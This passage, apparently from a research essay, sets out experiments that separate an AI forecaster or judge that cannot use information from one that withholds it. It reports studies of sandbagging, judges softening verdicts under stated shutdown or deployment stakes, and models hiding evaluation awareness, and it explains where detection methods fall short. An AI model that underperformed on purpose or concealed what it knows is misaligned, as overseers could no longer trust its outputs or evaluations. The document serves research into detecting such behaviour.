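That is formally correct, since the model has the current score. But a positive correlation means only that the mid-answer scores are too close to their average, like forecasts with a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope above 1. Spreading the scores out would remove the correlation, so the test does not identify anything in the text that the model missed. One possible cause is that the usual loss keeps rewarding larger gaps between final scores, so the mid-answer scores have to track final scores that keep changing during training.

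The checks also use the model's own final score as the target, not a human choice. A model that scored answers only by their length could pass all three checks if it predicted each answer's length well. Its final scores might still predict people's preferences poorly.

Separating preferred from rejected answers also affects the results, because it selects cases by their outcome. Suppose the current score is +1 or −1, and the rest of the answer adds +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the current score. The current score is then the best possible forecast of the final score. Suppose also that people always prefer an answer with a final score of 2, never prefer one with −2, and prefer one with 0 half the time.

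Among the preferred answers, the rest of the answer raises the score by 0.5 on average, so the current scores look too low. Among the rejected answers, the current scores look too high by the same amount. Nikulkov found this same pattern, so the first check isn't evidence against the model.

Separating preferred answers from rejected ones pushes the correlation in the negative direction. A preferred answer with a current score of −1 must have gained a point later, while one with a current score of +1 may have gained or lost a point. The correlation between the current score and the remaining change is −1/3 within each group, yet Nikulkov found a positive correlation. Combining the groups would increase the covariance further, because preferred answers tend to have both higher current scores and larger later gains. The separation therefore can't explain the result, and probably hides part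 of the excess caution in the mid-answer scores.

### What surface features explain

Two studies from 2026 used real preference data to examine which features influence reward models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two collections of human choices, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (137,000). They trained the same small reward model separately on 25 random subsets of each collection. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare the average probability that the 20 models trained on a pair gave to the human choice with the average from the five models that weren't trained on it.

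They then tried to predict these probabilities from 84 features of each answer, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, along with information about how the data was collected. The features explained 52% of the variation in PRISM and 38% in Community for pairs that the models had not trained on, and 56% and 63% for pairs in the training data.

These figures show that fairly simple features explain much of the models' behaviour, but they don't show that the models are inefficient. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, nothing else predicts their choices, and a reward model correctly gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being chosen. The model then gives the chosen answer a probability of 60% when that answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. Length explains all the variation in these probabilities, even though the model is efficient.

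Verhoeven and colleagues also conclude that reward models rely too much on length and compliance, because these features mattered more for new pairs than for training pairs. But any model that remembers some of its training pairs will rely less on general cues for those pairs. Running the pairwise error regression on new pairs would test more directly whether the weight on length is too large.

Their findings about the data collection are more informative. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 language models had written each answer. In Community, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A model that relies on such details may forecast well only within one collection, so a tester should also run the regression on data from another source. Verhoeven and colleagues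 caution that their results are associations and that five models per held-out pair give noisy estimates.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness. A language model had rewritten the correct and incorrect answers so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B in the ordinary way, then trained another on the same data weighted differently.

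| RM-Bench split | Answer with the more elaborate style | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | Incorrect one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

With ordinary training, reversing the style advantage lowered accuracy by 45 points, so an observer who knew only the styles could predict many of the model's mistakes. A model that knew nothing about correctness and always chose the more elaborate answer would score zero on the Hard split, so the below-chance score there isn't a sign of hidden knowledge, although such a score is in some tests.

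To find the new weights, Wang and colleagues estimated how emphasizing each of 74,508 training pairs would change the model's loss on the three splits. They then chose weights intended to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, and fell by 14.0 points on Easy and 1.4 points on a second benchmark.

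The correction also lowered accuracy by 44 points on the Easy split of sensitive-looking questions that a model should answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs, partly because the preferred answers were longer. But people had good reason to prefer these longer responses, since they answered questions that should be answered. Restoring the pairs' normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop.

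### When the labels are biased

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong link between length and score. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, a model with no information except length should score it only log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. The regression can detect a larger lead than that.

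The regression can't determine whether the labels are the right target. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being chosen passes the test and reproduces the bias. A model that gives it a 50% chance is right about quality, but longer answers win 10 percentage points more often than it predicts, just as if it had ignored length. These errors would be the same whether its developers deliberately corrected for length, as Wang and colleagues did, or the model left length out for reasons of its own.

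Collecting more labels doesn't solve this problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) models an answer's apparent quality as θ + cx, where θ is its real quality, x is a feature such as how elaborate it is, and c is the judge's bias toward that feature. Comparisons reveal only the sum, so adding any amount k to c and subtracting kx from θ leaves the predictions unchanged. In 48 sets of real judgments, every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

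The tester needs a standard that is independent of the labels, such as checked answers to mathematics problems. The tester can measure how style affects people's choices by showing them the same content in two styles, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is a bias, because a clear list may really be more useful than a dense paragraph.

The same question applies to differences between human and machine judges. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted human ratings from a language model's rating and features of the answers, which resembles the efficiency regression that includes the forecast. In comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, all six language models they tested gave less credit for length than people did. The models also gave less credit for creative, engaging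 answers and more for bold text.

This contradicts the common complaint that language models favour long answers. In a smaller comparison on questions about code, *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found that the models' scores rose slightly with length relative to human scores. The correlation was only 0.18, and the gap between human and model scores was smallest for answers of medium length, so a straight line describes the relationship poorly. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that such gaps may come from a bias in the language models, a bias in people, or a harmless difference in taste.

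### Language models as judges

Withholding is an unlikely explanation for the errors of a network trained only to predict preferences. Training discourages the network from leaving out useful evidence, because doing so would increase its loss, and its input normally contains only the prompt and the answer. Withholding is more plausible for a language model acting as a judge, which reads instructions, may learn what its verdict will lead to, and has habits from other kinds of training. The distinction isn't absolute, because most scoring networks start out as language models.

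A judge model can make predictable errors without any motive. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) argues that these errors are best understood as a mapping inside the model from surface cues, such as length or emotional tone, to scores.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for information that judges had but did not express. They tested 50 language models as judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, after averaging over both orders of the answers. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

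Much of that success could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. This makes it less likely that the judges lacked the information. But the probe had learned from human labels on similar questions, which the judges had not seen, so it may have learned a standard that the judges were not applying. Across eight benchmarks, a simpler probe beat the order-averaged verdicts by an average of 7 points, but it did slightly worse on two.

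Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information a probe can find, activations that affect the verdict, and information the judge used. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third, so their results can't show whether the judge ignored information or withheld it.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a motive by varying the stated consequences of the scores. Three language models judged whether 1,520 answers were safe. In some sessions, the prompt included a statement that models with low scores would be retrained or shut down, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of people. These statements contain no information about whether an answer is harmful, so they should not affect an efficient judge's verdicts.

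The largest change in 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It classified 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe with the ordinary prompt, but 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment. In the detailed results, the share of answers classified as unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The average fall was about 2.7 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other.

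Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, and suggest that the judges learned to avoid conflict in training. A judge inclined to help the other model would be lenient in all three situations, so the results don't rule out that motive. The results may also reflect the wording of the prompts. The ordinary prompt was a single short sentence, while the others added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". No prompt added a similar paragraph without stakes.

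The researchers also searched 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for references to the stakes and found none, which they take as evidence that the influence was invisible. But their search terms included "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear at least occasionally in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and other harms, so the search may have failed.

A judge that detected harm but withheld it would call fewer harmful answers unsafe, but its verdicts on safe answers should not change. On the first benchmark, when the prompt mentioned a shutdown, the share of answers that Qwen2.5-72B called unsafe fell from 96% to 92% for openly harmful answers and from 10% to 7.3% for safe ones. This looks less like withholding than like a higher threshold for calling anything unsafe, which made its verdicts less accurate on harmful answers and more accurate on safe ones.

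## Which follow-up experiments separate "cannot" from "will not"?

Suppose an AI forecaster's errors can be predicted from the poll in its prompt, and the tester has ruled out the false alarms described earlier. The model may be unable to use the poll, may neglect it out of habit, or may be withholding what the poll implies. To find out which, the tester has to change something about the model or its situation and see whether the errors change too. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

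| Experiment | Cannot use the information | Neglects it out of habit | Withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what follows from a good forecast | No change | No change, unless the new prompt also encourages effort | Use of the information changes with the stakes |
| Train on good forecasts | Slow improvement, or none if the model lacks the information | Improvement after a few examples | Improvement after a few examples, which may vanish outside training |
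| Ask two-way questions | About half right | Half right or better | About half right, or far fewer |
| Add noise to the model's weights | Worse forecasts | Usually worse forecasts | Sometimes better forecasts |

### Change the stakes

In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, the tester can tell the model that its developers will restrict it if its forecasts are accurate. The rest of the prompt stays the same. Let S be 1 in these sessions and 0 in the others, and let z be the information that the model seems to neglect. The regression is

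Y − f = α + βz + γS + δ(z × S) + u.

Here β is the slope of the errors on z at ordinary stakes, and δ is the change in that slope when accuracy disadvantages the model. In the example with a poll (A) and fundraising figures (B), a model that can't interpret fundraising figures has β = 0.2 and δ = 0. A model that uses the figures at ordinary stakes but leaves them out when accuracy disadvantages it has β = 0 and δ = 0.2. Its forecasts at ordinary stakes show that it can use the figures. As in Rambachan's analysis, z must not affect what the model stands to gain.

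It is more efficient to ask each question both ways in separate sessions, as Gupta and colleagues did with their judges. The outcome is then the same in both sessions and cancels out:

f₀ − f₁ = γ + δz + v,

where f₀ is the forecast at ordinary stakes and f₁ the forecast when accuracy has a cost. Suppose the model drops only a tenth of the weight on B, so that δ = 0.02, and its forecasts vary randomly by about 5 points between sessions. With one session per question, the tester needs about 13,000 resolved questions for 80% power. With both sessions, about 100 questions are enough, and none of them has to resolve.

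A change in δ could also come from a general loss of effort. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that discouraging wording reliably reduced models' effort and performance, while encouraging wording had mixed effects. The tester should therefore include a third prompt with a paragraph of similar length and tone but no stakes. Adding the interaction of S with A also helps, because a general loss of effort is an unlikely explanation if the model uses the poll as well as before and neglects only the fundraising figures.

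If δ is close to zero, the model may not have responded to the stakes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show why testers need a comparison condition that is known to change performance. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted rankings that predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their work won. AI judges who did not see the outcomes preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). But when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the models' work won 76.8% of comparisons. So the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement, but offering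 the models an outcome they preferred did not have that effect.

Harmful outcomes did make a difference. Work that would lead a sponsor to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman note that this looks like sandbagging, but some of the effect could come from mentioning a sponsor at all. A competition with a harmless sponsor would have been a better comparison.

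Incentives seem to change a model's behavior more when the prompt states them explicitly. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between reports that revealed or suppressed the factors behind an answer. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each report, they overwhelmingly suppressed the factors under one audit rule and revealed them under another. They revealed the factors much less often when they had to work out the best choice from a description of the rule. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that incentives had little effect when they only restated a goal the model already had.

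A model may also doubt that the stakes are real because it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

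If a model suspects a test in a share q of sessions, and in those sessions behaves the same way regardless of the stakes stated in the prompt, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − q)δ. If q is 0.8, the effect is a fifth as large and the tester needs 25 times as many questions to detect it. A model that withholds information whenever it suspects a test would show the same slope on z at both levels of stakes, just as a model that cannot use the information would.

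*Propensities Please* (2026) tries to make the stakes believable by first training the model on invented documents about them. The model's accuracy on open-ended questions about this invented world rose from 33% to 100%. The model then continues a quiz in which it has already answered 10 questions correctly. Any model that answers more than 10 correctly will lose some of its capabilities. A model that deliberately fails the next question shows a propensity to sandbag, but as the paper acknowledges, this doesn't prove that it sandbagged on any other test.

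If a model writes out its reasoning, the tester can also replace that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took 2,419 answers on which models had underperformed and replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a control prompt. In 99.3% of cases, the original reasoning discussed the evaluation and the replacement restored the correct answer. This is not surprising, because the replacement may have contained the solution. The fact that a model could produce such reasoning under the control prompt is stronger evidence of ability.

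### Train the model on its errors

Training can show whether a model is able to remove the pattern from its errors, and how much it has to learn to do so. Consider a network whose final layer combines features h₁ to hₖ into a score

s = w₁h₁ + … + wₖhₖ + b

and reports the probability p = σ(s), where σ is the logistic function. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, its derivative with respect to the weight wⱼ is (p − Y)hⱼ. At the optimum, these derivatives average zero over the training questions, so for every feature

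average of (Y − p)hⱼ = 0.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero makes the average error zero too. The errors are therefore uncorrelated with every feature that feeds the final layer. This is the equation for an efficient forecast, with the features in place of g.

The result holds exactly only if training adjusts the final layer and reaches the optimum without any penalty on large weights. If the loss is the Brier score, the derivative has an extra factor of 2p(1 − p), so the errors are uncorrelated with the features only after weighting by p(1 − p). When a language model writes "60%" as text, the condition applies to the probability of each token, so it does not guarantee that the stated forecast is efficient.

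The errors on the training questions will therefore almost automatically show no pattern, which reveals little about the model, so the tester has to repeat the regression on new questions. If an earlier layer has discarded the poll, the poll can still predict the errors even after the final layer has been trained to its optimum.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tried this on the language model Qwen3-32B. They used the same kind of artificial series as Bini and colleagues, with persistence ρ and noise with a standard deviation of 20. The model saw 40 past values and predicted the changes over the next two periods. At each round, they measured how much the model had revised its forecast of the next value since the previous round, and regressed the forecast error on that revision.

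They then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 observations from other series, using the best possible forecast as each target instead of the actual outcome. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged.

The table shows the slopes for six values of ρ, each based on 1,248 forecasts. The two middle columns are calculations of what other causes would produce.

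| ρ | Slope before tuning | If noise were the only fault | If the model always predicted no change | Slope after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | not calculable this way | 0 | −0.027 |

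All the slopes were highly significant before tuning, and none was significant afterwards. Gao and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as overreaction to recent values. But noise also makes the slope negative. When there is no news, as when ρ is 0, equal noise in both forecasts gives a slope of −0.5.

The noise column allows the two forecasts to have different amounts of noise. Let V₁ be the variance of the one-period forecasts beyond that of the best possible forecasts, and V₂ the same for the two-period forecasts. If all this extra variance is noise, the slope is

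β = −V₁/(400ρ² + V₁ + V₂).

With the published standard deviations, this formula comes within about 0.03 of each of the first five slopes. It doesn't work for ρ = 1, because such a series has no stable variance, but noise with a standard deviation of about 15 in each forecast would give a slope of −0.26. Noise alone could therefore explain the whole pattern.

Noise may still not be the right explanation, because when ρ is 0, a model that follows the latest value produces the same slope as one with an equal amount of random noise. Regressing the error on the latest value would separate the two. The slope of that regression would be about −0.94 if the extra variance came entirely from following the latest value, and zero if it came entirely from noise.

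When ρ is low, the model seems more likely to be following the latest value than making noisy forecasts. The researchers asked it to forecast changes, so a purely noisy forecaster would have to cancel the latest value exactly and then add a random number of about the same size. They also had the model always choose its most likely next token, which rules out random sampling as a source of noise, although a model may still react erratically to irrelevant details in the numbers.

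A second experiment gives better evidence that the model extrapolates. The model forecast monthly returns for S&P 500 companies from their past returns, without names or dates. Its forecasts rose by 0.394 points for each extra point of return in the latest month, while actual returns fell by 0.048. The slope of its errors (actual minus forecast) on the latest return was therefore about −0.44, which independent noise can't explain. After fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, the model's forecasts for 2016 to 2024 fell by 0.120 points for each extra point. The error slope rose to about 0.07, so the training seems to have overcorrected.

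The tuned model in the first experiment also had a fault, despite its clean regression results. When ρ is 0, the best forecast is always 0, but the model's two-period forecasts averaged 6. The regression did not detect this because it uses only the errors of the one-period forecasts. Tuning still made the model much better. At ρ = 0, the standard deviation of its one-period forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0, which lowered their mean squared error from about 757 to 416, close to the minimum of 400.

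### Count how much the model had to learn

Qwen3-32B could have learned a new skill from 30,000 observations, so its improvement doesn't show that it could already forecast well. Fast improvement would be more informative. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. For each training example, the method takes the model's loss just before it learns from that example and subtracts the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the amount of useful information the model absorbed.

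Suppose training lowers the loss from 1 bit per question to 0.5. If the loss falls to its final level after three examples, the model has absorbed about 1.5 bits. If it falls steadily over 2,000 examples, the total is about 500 bits. The first result suggests that the model already had the ability, and the second suggests that it learned something new.

*Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that one example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many parameters were trained, and found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap.

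A model can also improve quickly without having had a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model may first learn the format of the answers, and that one example can sometimes reveal an entire rule. A forecaster might learn to "move halfway to the poll" from a handful of examples without having understood polls before. To check this, the tester can train the model on an invented indicator whose meaning it could not have known. If the model learns to use that indicator just as quickly, its rapid learning about the poll is weak evidence of hidden ability.

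The examples should contain good forecasts, not just outcomes, because a few yes-or-no outcomes mostly reflect chance. The tester should also check the model afterwards in sessions that look like ordinary use. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that models able to distinguish training from deployment could perform well during training and then return to sandbagging.

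Fast recovery after a few examples is evidence against "cannot" but not enough to establish "will not", because a model may recover this way whether it neglected the poll out of habit or withheld it.

### Look for scores below chance

Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions whose correct answers are in random positions. A model that lacks the information should get about 50 right, and so should one that withholds it by guessing. The probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.002, so a score of 35 suggests that the model is avoiding answers it knows.

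Scoring below chance is weaker evidence of withholding for forecasts than for questions of fact. If 100 questions all depend on one election, an upset can make a well-informed forecaster wrong on most of them, so the questions should concern unrelated events. A model can also score below chance because it confuses the answer labels. Villuri and colleagues found this in one of the small models they tested.

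*Below-Chance Blindness* reports that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake poor results, so clinicians combine several tests. In the April 2026 study, three small language models were told to underperform on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama-3-8B obeyed, but mostly by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. When the researcher asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3%, so both could avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform had not led them to do it.

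In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the answer options to test whether their original order had caused Llama's preference for E and F. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. But its choices were not purely positional, because it gave the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of questions. This was below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirming the pattern on individual questions.

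A forecaster might underperform in a similar way by reporting the same few probabilities whatever the evidence. Its errors would be predictable from the information it neglected, just as if it had never seen that information, but it would use fewer distinct probabilities when the stakes changed. Cacioli warns that only one model showed the positional pattern, that a more capable model might not, and that nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure produce the pattern in honest models.

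### Disturb the weights or read the activations

Adding random noise to a model's weights usually makes its answers worse. But if the model is suppressing an ability, the noise may disrupt the suppression more than the ability, and performance may rise. For a forecaster, the tester should check whether the slope of the errors on z moves towards zero. The Brier score is less useful because noise in the forecasts can worsen it even if the model starts using z.

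The largest test of such methods in these circumstances gave discouraging results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, of which three were honest and two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. Using different prompts and the models' answers and activations, it classified only one of the five correctly and mislabelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

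| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for deception | Clearly raised scores for one of the two | Some false alarms |
| Training on one correct example | Full recovery in both, although the team found only one before time ran out | Gains of 10 points in some tests |
| Noise in the weights (tried after the contest) | Best accuracy averaged 1.094 times the original on tasks where they underperformed | Not a separate comparison; the ratio was 1.038 on tasks without sandbagging |

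The difference between the noise ratios was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two sets of ratios overlapped heavily. The standard deviations appear to be 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen task with sandbagging would have a higher ratio than one without it only about two thirds of the time. The ratio also uses the best result from several noise levels, so chance alone tends to push it above 1. Ratios were much higher, at about 2, for models that Taylor and colleagues had only prompted to sandbag.

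Training on one example was the most useful method, but it exaggerated the hidden ability of one sandbagger, which improved by about 35 points after training but by only 13 with the password. Honest models also went from poor to almost perfect play at tic-tac-toe after one example, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning game.

Examples from other tasks restored performance in the model that underperformed broadly, but not in the one that underperformed on a single task. A tester who suspects that a forecaster withholds information about one topic should therefore train it on that topic. Taylor and colleagues caution that they directly trained their models to underperform, and that sandbagging might be easier or harder to detect in a model that does it without being trained to.

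Changing the activations can give stronger evidence than reading them, because it shows whether they affect the answer. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) used two to five pairs of examples to find a direction in the activations that separated honest from sandbagged answers. Setting the activations along that direction to their honest value recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance in eleven models trained to sandbag. But sandbagging caused by prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each had a different direction, so a tester without honest answers from the suspected model may not know which direction to look for.

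### From the first regression to a claim of withholding

These experiments are most useful in an order that rules out the cheaper explanations first:

1. Choose the variable z and the sample size in advance. Run the efficiency regression on new questions, with standard errors that allow for related outcomes.
2. Check for causes other than neglected information. Ask for forecasts more than once to remove the bias from noise, recheck a random sample of outcomes, and test whether an asymmetric loss could explain the errors.
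3. Establish that the model had z by putting it in the prompt, and ask in separate sessions what it implies.
4. Find out whether the model can use z. A condition in which it already does so is the best evidence. Otherwise, train a copy on a few good forecasts, and compare it with an honest model and with a copy trained on an invented indicator.
5. Randomize the stakes on the untrained model, asking each question both ways. Include a prompt with no stakes and an incentive that is known to change the model's behaviour. Then reverse the stakes, to see whether the use of z reverses too.
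6. Look for supporting evidence in the model's reasoning, answer patterns and activations, using methods that the tester has already tried on both honest and sandbagging models.
7. Repeat the stakes experiment with new questions and different wording.

Step 3 can show that the model failed to use information it had, and step 4 can show that it was able to use it. A claim of withholding also requires step 5. The model must use z when accuracy is harmless to it and leave z out when accuracy is harmful to it, and this difference must reappear in step 7. If the stakes make no difference, the tester should report the smallest effect the experiment could have detected and how often the model seemed to suspect a test.
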